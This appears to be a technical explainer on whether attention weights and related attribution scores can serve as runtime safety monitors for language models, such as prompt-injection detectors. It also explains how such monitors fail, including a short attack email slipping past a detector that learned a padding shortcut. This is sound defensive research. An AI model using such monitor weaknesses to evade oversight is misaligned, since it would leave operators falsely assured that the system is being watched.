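# When attention-based attributions can be trusted for runtime safety monitoring of language models

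## Attention weights, attribution scores and runtime monitors

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks whose central operation, attention, carries information from one position in the text to another. Whenever a transformer runs, it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the update of the current one. Because the model already computes these weights, researchers have long used them as a guide to which parts of an input the model relied on. More recently, researchers have used the weights to build safety monitors, which run alongside a model in use and raise an alarm when something seems to be going wrong.

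Runtime monitors look for several kinds of failure. An assistant may obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email (indirect prompt injection), assert things that its source documents do not support (hallucination), or answer a harmful request because the user has phrased it to get around the model's safety training (a jailbreak). Whether attention weights can warn of any of these failures depends on what the weights measure, which depends on where they are in the network.

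### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the decoder-only version used in GPT-like models. This version splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

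Each of the two parts adds its output to the vector it works on rather than replacing it. This addition is called the residual connection. The vector at a given position and layer, called a hidden state, is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities.

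An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel; the original base model had eight. Each head multiplies the incoming hidden states by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value vector. Stacking these vectors into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

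where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. For a single token $i$ it works as follows. The head takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the numbers from growing too large. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each result and divides by the total, so that the outcomes are positive and sum to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These are the attention weights, $a_{ij}$. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, and a further learned matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream, as Ferrando and colleagues call the running total. Tokens that come later in the text get a raw score of minus infinity, hence a weight of zero, because the model must not see what it has yet to predict.

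An attention weight sets how much of a value vector goes into one head's weighted sum. It does not show what that vector contains or what later layers do with it.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about 500 million attention weights for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and most software discards them immediately. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes how FlashAttention, the default method in current systems, computes attention in small tiles on the graphics chip without ever writing out the full matrix of weights. A monitor must therefore either recompute the weights from the hidden states or collect summary statistics inside the attention code. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) took the first approach in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, and recomputing the weights took less than half the time of an ordinary run of the model. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) takes the second. Both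 approaches require some extra computation, but little compared with the alternatives to attention weights.

### Three ways to turn attention into a score

An attribution score is a number for how much, according to some method, a part of the input influenced an output. The simplest one to build from attention is average attention. For a part of the input $s$ (a token, a sentence, a whole document) and a generated passage $Y$, it is

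$$\tau_s=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i\in Y}\sum_{j\in s}a^{l,h}_{ij}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each. In words: add up the attention that falls on $s$, then average over the generated tokens, heads and layers. Every head gets an equal vote, including those whose weights bear no relation to the answer.

Averaging also ignores the order of the layers. By the tenth layer, the hidden state at the position of the word "bank" holds material from many other tokens, so attention to that position is no longer attention to "bank" alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens. They average the heads in each layer into one matrix $W^{(l)}$ and mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual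 connection. Then they multiply the results through the stack:

$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,W^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ adds up every path by which information from token $j$ could have reached position $i$, weighting each path by the product of the attention weights along it.

Suppose a decoder processes two tokens. In every layer, the second token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first and 0.4 to itself, while the first, with nothing before it, attends only to itself. After the half-and-half mixing, the second token draws 0.3 from the first and 0.7 from itself. The first token's share is $0.3+0.7\times0.3=0.51$ over two layers and $1-0.7^{10}\approx0.97$ over ten, even though the attention weights are the same in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on encoders, where tokens can also attend to later ones. They warned that rollout is biased towards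 early tokens in decoders and advised correcting for this before using it there. Chat models are decoders, so the warning applies to most of the systems anyone would want to monitor.

Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it weights attention and the residual connection equally by convention, not from any measurement of the model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for propagation as rollout defines it, not for how the hidden states actually evolve.

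Security work mostly uses a third score, the share of attention that falls on one region of the prompt. Hung and colleagues built a prompt-injection detector on it in *Attention Tracker* (2024). Their focus score takes the attention from the last token of the prompt to the user's instruction and averages it over a chosen set of heads. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code in fact computes a ratio for each head,

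$$FS=\frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

with $A(I)$ the head's total attention to the instruction and $A(D)$ its total attention to the outside data, such as an email. (Here $I$ is the instruction, not the identity matrix.) The difference can be large. If a head gives 0.3 to the instruction, 0.1 to the email and the other 0.6 to the opening token of the text, a common resting place for surplus attention that researchers call an attention sink, the plain sum is 0.3 and the ratio 0.75. In either form, a low score suggests that the email has displaced the instruction.

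### Ablations and gradients

Checking an attention score requires some other measure of influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence by removal: a part of the input influenced the output if taking it away would substantially change what the model generates. Ablation measures this directly. Let $f(x)$ be the probability the model assigns to the output of interest, given input $x$. The leave-one-out score of part $i$ is

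$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input without that part. Each score takes one extra forward pass, that is, one more run of the network from input to output. A document of 40 sentences needs 40 extra passes, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens scored one at a time needs 1,000. A common economy is to remove random groups of parts and fit a linear model to the results; Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 such runs per example.

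Ablation also has problems. One can delete a token, replace it with a placeholder as Abnar and Zuidema did, or block attention to it in every head as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, and these methods can give different scores. Ferrando and colleagues warn that text with missing tokens may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the gaps themselves cause part of the change in output. Ablation can also underrate repeated information. If an email gives the date of a meeting twice, deleting either mention alone may change nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero.

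Gradient attribution asks how the output would respond to a tiny change in each embedding. This takes a backward pass, which works through the network in reverse and yields the derivatives with respect to all inputs together. The gradient times input score of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{GI}_i=\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\cdot x_i$$

with $x_i$ now the token's embedding. One forward and one backward pass cover the whole prompt, however long it is. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, likewise score every input token from a single backward pass, and they object to attention-based scores on the ground that these do not directly measure causal influence.

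But a derivative describes a function only near the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. Setting $x$ to zero would lower the output from 0.993 to 0, but gradient times input is only 0.034 because the curve is almost flat at $x=1$.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with flat spots by adding up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for text, often an all-zero embedding) to the actual input:

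$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is a single number in the input, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. In the example above, the integral recovers the full 0.993. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each requiring a forward and a backward pass.

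The drawback of integrated gradients is that their results depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients credit each input with one half. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, they give all the credit to the second input. Leave-one-out, if removing an input means setting it to zero, credits each input with 1, because removing either one makes the product zero. All three results are correct answers to different questions, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

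Comparing attention scores with ablation results is more informative than comparing them with gradients. Most people who ask whether an email influenced a reply want to know whether the reply would have been different without it. Ablation tests this directly by removing the email, while a gradient only estimates the effect. Both comparisons test faithfulness, the degree to which attribution scores match what influenced the model's output.

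### What a runtime monitor does

An attention monitor reduces the attention weights to one risk score for each input, or for each step of a longer task, and compares it with a threshold. In Kawasaki and Lee's description of Attention Tracker, the operator uses labelled examples to set the threshold, and the monitor flags any input whose focus score falls below it. The response to an alarm is a separate choice, and the system might block the input, ask a person, or only write to a log.

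That choice also depends on when a score becomes available. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) distinguish scores available before the model starts to answer, which can stop a response or a tool call, from scores that depend on the response itself, which can only support monitoring or a late intervention. They also explain that such a monitor needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal computation. The developer of a closed model has this access, as does a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but a customer who only exchanges text with a model over the internet does not.

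Runtime monitors can also use a model's hidden states. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these states, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses probes to catch an agent's mistakes in calling software tools before the call goes through. Probes are the natural alternative to attention monitors because they need the same access to the model and also work during an ordinary run.

Two numbers recur in evaluations of monitors. The first is AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say two malicious emails score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a malicious with a harmless email, three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. (For a score like the focus score, where low means danger, one reverses the sign first.)

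The other number, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and it is defined only for a given threshold. At 0.7, the monitor in the example flags no harmless email and misses one attack. At 0.3, it catches both attacks but flags one of the two harmless emails, a false-positive rate of 50%. The AUROC is 0.75 whichever threshold is used. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that there is a threshold an operator could accept.

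### Explanation and alarm

A score used as an explanation must be faithful to what influenced the output. The test is to delete the input sentences it ranks highest and check whether the output's probability drops more than when other sentences are deleted. A score used as an alarm doesn't need to identify a cause, but it must predict failures on new data, which can be tested using fresh cases with known outcomes.

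Suppose an assistant summarises emails, and a monitor flags attacks using the share of attention that falls on the email. Suppose also that attackers pad their emails with filler, and that longer emails draw a larger share. The monitor will keep detecting new attacks for as long as attackers keep padding, even if the model ignores the filler completely and the share is a very inaccurate measure of the email's influence on the response. Now suppose the share measures influence perfectly. A good summary of a harmless email depends almost wholly on that email, and the response to a malicious email depends on it just as much. Both score 0.9, which is correct in each case, but the score can't separate attacks from harmless emails and its AUROC is 0.5.

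Gupta and Tembey cite a real case similar to the padded email, a study by Li and colleagues in which the length, position or surface look of the text could account for the headline result of an injection probe. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield and Im (2026) trained monitors on hidden states from altered versions of a transcript, with different wording or chat formatting, to predict what the model had done in the original run. Monitors with access to the original computation outperformed the best monitor trained on altered versions by at most 0.014 AUROC. This shows how much a detector can predict without access to the computation that produced the behaviour, but the figure does not carry over to attention because the monitors used hidden states.

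A shortcut like this does no harm until it stops working. In the example, the monitor raises no alarm when an attacker sends a short email, and an operator who took its score for a measure of influence has no reason to expect that. The operator is falsely assured that the system is being watched, when the monitor would miss the failures that matter. Tests on held-out cases from the same collection will not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too. *Beyond the Black Box* therefore reports separate results for unseen episodes from the dataset that supplied the training data and for a different benchmark, with no retraining or threshold changes in between.

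## Why a heavily attended token may have little influence

An attention head sums value vectors weighted by attention, so a token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. That vector may be long or short, and may point in the same direction as the rest of the sum or against it. Later layers can then strengthen or weaken the token's effect without changing its attention weight.

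### The size and direction of the value vector

In attention's weighted sum, a value vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes twice as much as one of length 1 with a weight of 1. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives this example and reports that in GPT-2, tokens with low attention weights can have much longer value vectors. Value-weighted attention accounts for this by multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, $a_{ij}\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert$, where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after a learned matrix maps it into the residual stream.

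Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this score in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and applied it to BERT, an encoder from Google, on 992 Wikipedia passages. By raw weight, the separator token that marks the end of a passage looked like one of the most important tokens. But its value-weighted attention was small, because its vector tended to be shorter when it received more weight (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, while attention weights hardly depended on word frequency. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly through vector length, which attention weights leave out.

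Length is not enough either, since two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the score:

$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of the attention step, and the cosine runs from 1 for a vector that points the same way as the output to −1 for one that points the opposite way. The scores of all tokens sum to 1, but a single score can be negative. To test these scores, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much worse each model then predicted the text. At every removal rate, predictions worsened most when the tokens were ranked by contribution weights and least when they were ranked by raw attention. The test somewhat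 favours contribution weights, because zeroing a value vector removes the term they measure. Deleting words from the prompt instead could give a different ranking.

A more basic problem is that different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Later layers receive the same output either way, yet an attribution score built from the weights would rate the middle token much higher in the first case. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives generally exist once a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, and prompts now often run to thousands of tokens. When Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect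 on the output, the peak of attention on the separator in BERT's middle layers disappeared, which fits the finding that the separator's value vectors are short.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator behaves like the attention sinks of later models. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head must distribute all of its attention even when no token in the text is relevant to it. In decoders, that attention usually goes to the first token, which every later position can attend to. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Since the first token is normally a fixed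 start marker, attribution by average attention would assign almost half the credit for that model's answers to a token that is the same in every prompt.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) shows that any softmax attention model must form a sink to solve a task in which it combines information from the context when a trigger token appears and outputs zero otherwise. A variant whose attention weights need not sum to 1 can solve the same task without a sink.

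*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) provides the strongest evidence that a sink can contribute nothing to a head's output. It reports training models with an extra learnable key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, which received a lot of attention but added nothing to the weighted sum of values, and the models performed about as well as before. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) calls a head dormant when it concentrates its attention on a sink and so adds very little to the residual stream. The weight on a sink can therefore be informative about the head, and researchers have tried using it to detect hallucination, but it does not measure the sink's contribution.

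Some sinks do have content, so an operator cannot assume that every sink is inert. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied models that take both images and text, in which a few image patches often draw heavy attention whatever the question. They edited the keys of these patches so that the patches no longer drew it. In the four affected models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, the attention returned to the sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. In Gemma-4, however, most layers attend only within a limited window, which is often too short to reach the sink in the text, and image patches take its place. The value vectors of these patches are of ordinary size and dominate the output of those layers.

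Even an empty sink can matter to the model. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that when models process a long stream of text and discard older material, they need the first few tokens to keep their predictions stable. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which the hidden states of different tokens blend too much, by taking weight that would otherwise go to other tokens.

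### Two tokens and two meanings of influence

Suppose, for simplicity, that a head attends to only two tokens and that their values are single numbers. Token A has weight 0.9 and value 0.1. Token B has weight 0.1 and value 5. The output is $0.09+0.5=0.59$, so B contributes about 85% of it despite having a ninth of A's weight.

We can also measure influence by deleting each token in turn and rescaling the remaining weight to 1, as the softmax would. Deleting B lowers the output by 0.49 to 0.1, while deleting A raises it by 4.41 to 5. By this test, A matters nine times as much as B, although A supplied only 15% of the sum.

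A little algebra gives the general rule. If $o$ is the head's output and $o_{-j}$ its output without token $j$, then

$$o-o_{-j}=\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(v_j-o)$$

The effect of deleting a token depends on its weight and on how far its value lies from the current output. A token with a value of zero can have a large effect if it holds most of the weight, while a token whose value equals the output has no effect, however much attention it receives. A third version of the test, used by Cunningham and Muça Cirone, sets a token's value to zero and leaves the weights unchanged. In this version, zeroing A's value changes the output by 0.09 and zeroing B's changes it by 0.5.

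Whether A or B has more influence therefore depends on what "influence" means. B supplies a larger share of the sum, but removing A would change the output more, because A's presence reduces B's weight. A sink affects the output in the same way as A. Value-weighted attention describes the sum more accurately than raw attention does, but it does not measure how much the output would change if a token were removed.

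### Mixing, the residual connection and the feed-forward layers

The discussion so far has assumed that each position holds its own token's content, which is true only at the input to the first layer. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each hidden state in BERT came from the token at that position, using the gradient of the hidden state with respect to each input embedding. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own token at 30% of positions. Yet a linear map could recover the original token from the final hidden state 93% of the time. A token can therefore be recovered from a hidden state that comes mostly from other tokens, so recovering it doesn't prove that attention to the position is attention to the token.

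In a decoder, this mixing runs only from earlier text to later text. The hidden states of a user's instruction can therefore contain material from an email that comes before it in the prompt, but not from one that comes after it. When the email comes first, a monitor that adds up attention to the instruction may also be counting material from the email, with no sign that this is happening.

Attention weights also leave out what a position carries forward through the residual connection. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of each updated vector in BERT comes from other positions rather than from the position itself. The figure was 97.1% using attention weights alone, but 18.8% after the researchers included the lengths of the vectors, the residual connection and layer normalisation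 (a step that rescales each hidden state). Attention rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal shares, which puts the figure at 48.6%, so it also overstates mixing in BERT. In the earlier rollout example, lowering attention's share from 0.5 to 0.19 would reduce the first token's score over ten layers from 0.97 to 0.70. The right share varies by model and layer, and the 0.19 comes from BERT, which is an encoder.

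Feed-forward networks do not move information between positions, but they can change which token's contribution at a position has the most effect. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0,x-1)$, where token A contributes 0.9 to $x$ and token B contributes 0.2. The unit outputs 0.1, but removing either token reduces the output to zero, so B is as necessary as A despite contributing less. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that feed-forward networks changed the ranking of token-to-token contributions in both BERT and GPT-2, most strongly in particular layers. The residual connections and normalisation around these networks partly cancelled the changes.

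*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps track of all this by splitting every hidden state into one vector per input token and carrying these vectors through each part of the network. At a feed-forward unit, it replaces the curved activation function with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct output at the current input. This is an approximation. The line divides the output in proportion to the inputs, so it would credit A and B above with 0.082 and 0.018, although the output needs both. DecompX nevertheless beat gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods in faithfulness tests on encoder classifiers. It needs a separate vector for every pair of tokens, so on long prompts it takes far more computation and memory than reading off attention weights.

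### The missing sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they do not show whether a token raised or lowered the probability of an output. In a restaurant review that praises the service and calls the food horrible, both comments may receive high attention weights, but they move a sentiment classifier toward opposite labels.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this misleads. The test removed the input feature with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell, as it should if the feature had supported the answer. With features ranked by raw attention, confidence rose instead in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. With each attention weight multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative, confidence rose in 2%,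 3% and 6% of cases. The text models were small networks of older types with a single attention mechanism, so the percentages are weak evidence about current language models. However, the problem arises because attention weights cannot be negative and so cannot show that a feature counted against the answer, which is also true in newer models.

The sign of a token's influence, meaning whether it pushes the model toward or away from a behavior, can be all that matters for monitoring. An assistant may attend heavily to a hidden instruction whether it obeys the instruction or notices it and refuses.

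### Attention, gradients and LIME in one model

Most of these gaps show up in a single set of equations. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, took a text classifier simple enough to analyse by hand and derived what three kinds of explanation would give for it. The classifier has one attention layer and a linear final layer. With a single head, its output is

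$$f(x)=w\cdot\sum_t a_t v_t$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the final layer, and a positive result means a positive review. The attention explanation for token $t$ is simply $a_t$. (With several heads, it is the average or the maximum over them.)

The gradient with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=a_t\,W_v^{\top}w+\frac{a_t}{\sqrt d}\;w\cdot\Big(v_t-\sum_s a_s v_s\Big)\,W_k^{\top}q$$

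where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the query and $d$ is its length. The first term covers the effect of changing the token's value. The second covers the effect of changing its key, which shifts weight to or from the other tokens, and it contains the same distance between value and output as the deletion rule above.

LIME is a version of the random-group ablation described earlier, with a placeholder standing in for each removed word. For a word that occurs once in a long document, Lopardo and colleagues show that its LIME score is approximately

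$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac32\;w\cdot(a_t v_t-a'_t v'_t)$$

where $a'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value that the placeholder would have in the same position.

Gradient times input and LIME share a leading term, $a_t\,(w\cdot v_t)$, which is the attention weight times the value as the final layer uses it. Attention often correlates with both methods because $a_t$ is a factor in this term, but it leaves out $w\cdot v_t$. If $w\cdot v_t=0$, the final layer cancels the token's value, yet the attention explanation is still $a_t$. The token's own term drops out of its LIME score, and gradient times input keeps only the part that comes from competition for attention weight. If $w\cdot v_t$ is negative, the leading term is negative too, but $a_t$ is still positive. LIME can also mislead, because a token scores near zero whenever the placeholder has a similar weighted value.

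Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbations offer more useful insight than attention weights alone. Their argument is convincing for their classifier, but that model has no residual connection, no feed-forward network and no second layer in which tokens could mix. Their LIME formula also relies on an assumption that keeps the raw attention scores within fixed bounds as the text grows. Every weight must then shrink towards zero, so no attention sink can hold half of the attention in a long prompt. The formula does not cover cases like token A, whose removal matters mostly because of the weight it frees. They offer no equivalent formula for deeper networks, so the size of the gap between attention and the other methods has to be measured there.

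## How closely attention agrees with ablations and gradients

Researchers first measured this gap on a large scale in 2019, using small text classifiers. Many papers at the time displayed attention weights as heatmaps and treated the most heavily weighted words as the reason for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that this practice assumes that attention weights correlate with other measures of a word's importance and that changing the weights changes the output. If the output stayed the same, the alternative weights would explain it just as well. They tested both assumptions and found that neither held consistently.

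### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Their main model was a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a hidden state after each one. A single attention layer combined the hidden states into one vector, which a final layer turned into a prediction. They also trained a simpler averaging model, which computes each word's vector from that word alone. The tasks included classifying texts, answering questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

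For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, unrelated rankings have a τ near 0, and rankings with a τ of 0.4 agree on 70% of pairs.

| Task | Recurrent model, gradient | Recurrent model, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
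|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

*Mean τ between attention weights and each other measure in a selection of tasks from Jain and Wallace. Ranges cover the two classes.*

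The recurrent model's figures are probably low because of the mixing described earlier, since a recurrent hidden state also contains information from the surrounding words. The averaging model has no such mixing. Its high correlation with gradients is partly a result of the method. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But leave-one-out scores don't involve this step, and attention also agreed with them better in the averaging model than in the recurrent one, by about 0.375 on average.

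Kendall's τ has its own weakness, because it counts every pair of words equally. The average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 words. If two methods agreed perfectly on the two most important words and ordered the other 177 at random, the expected τ would be only 0.02. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that unimportant words might lower their figures. They answered that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, although noise should have lowered that correlation too. This is a reasonable answer, but gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure changes in the output, which attention does not, so they may order the unimportant words similarly for that reason. The low correlations therefore show that the full rankings differ, but not how often attention misses the few words that matter most.

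### Different weights, same output

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among them, 100 times for each text. In one negative film review, the heaviest weight was on "waste", yet shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. The results were similar for many other texts, including some in which one word received most of the attention.

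They then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. The differences they found were often close to the maximum. For the film review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the prediction unchanged.

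Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few telltale words determine it. Prompt injection may be closer to this case than to film reviews, since a single sentence can determine what the model does.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model learns the components that compute its attention weights together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead overwrote those weights by hand, separately for each text, and did not show that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. A classifier that combines 179 hidden states into a single number can reach that number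 in many ways.

They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions with equal weights on every word and comparing F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. On the hockey and baseball posts, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. This task also has the lowest correlations in the table above, and attention can hardly explain the predictions of a model that does almost as well without it. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped somewhat there.

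Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. Their training loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's prediction $\hat y_a$ is from the original's $\hat y_b$. The second rewards distance between their attention weights $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. On IMDB, one such model's attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 and its F1 was just as high. So real models with the same behaviour can have quite different attention, although their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found by overwriting.

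Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simple network that sees every word without its context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. They concluded that the original attention had captured meaningful information about which words matter.

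The attention weights had captured which words help to predict the right label. But the simple network did not make the original predictions, so its success cannot show which words the original model relied on. The experiment therefore supports attention as an alarm more than as an explanation. The imitation experiment also matters for alarms, because if two models can behave alike but attend differently, retraining a model could change an attention monitor's scores with no visible change in behaviour. Sometimes a new random seed is enough to change attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the original model with eight seeds, attention stayed much the same on short film reviews but varied widely on the records of patients without diabetes.

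### Zeroing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test closer to an ablation in the same year. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their main models attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, and sorted texts into five or ten classes.

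Zeroing the largest weight changed the decision in 9% to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a weight chosen at random. The most attended sentence mattered more than other sentences, but it was rarely decisive. Repetition probably explains part of this, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. The vectors for those sentences may all lie close to the weighted average, and the deletion rule in the previous section then predicts a small effect from removing one.

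Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the decision changed, ordering them either by attention or by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix context, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which gradients did better outnumbered those on which attention did better by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without a context-mixing encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the difference that Jain and Wallace saw between recurrent and averaging models, and it suggested that attention might also do worse than gradients in transformers, which mix tokens in every layer.

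### Transformers

The three papers from 2019 tested mostly recurrent models with a single attention layer, and none tested a transformer. Liu and colleagues' violation test checks whether the top-scored feature has the sign that its score implies. They also applied it to VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images. They also measured the rank correlation between the size of each feature's score and the size of the effect of removing that feature, ignoring direction.

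| Score | Share with the wrong direction | Rank correlation with removal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.468 | 0.000 |
| Raw attention (last layer) | 0.454 | 0.360 |
| Attention rollout | 0.434 | 0.105 |
| Gradient times input | 0.501 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.318 |
| Attention times gradient (all layers) | 0.212 | 0.434 |

*Averages for the transformer models, from Liu and colleagues.*

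Raw attention got the direction of effects wrong almost as often as random scores did. But it ranked effects by size better than either pure gradient method, so attention looks better than gradients in these models if a comparison ignores direction. Rollout's rank correlation was less than a third of raw attention's, even though rollout uses every layer.

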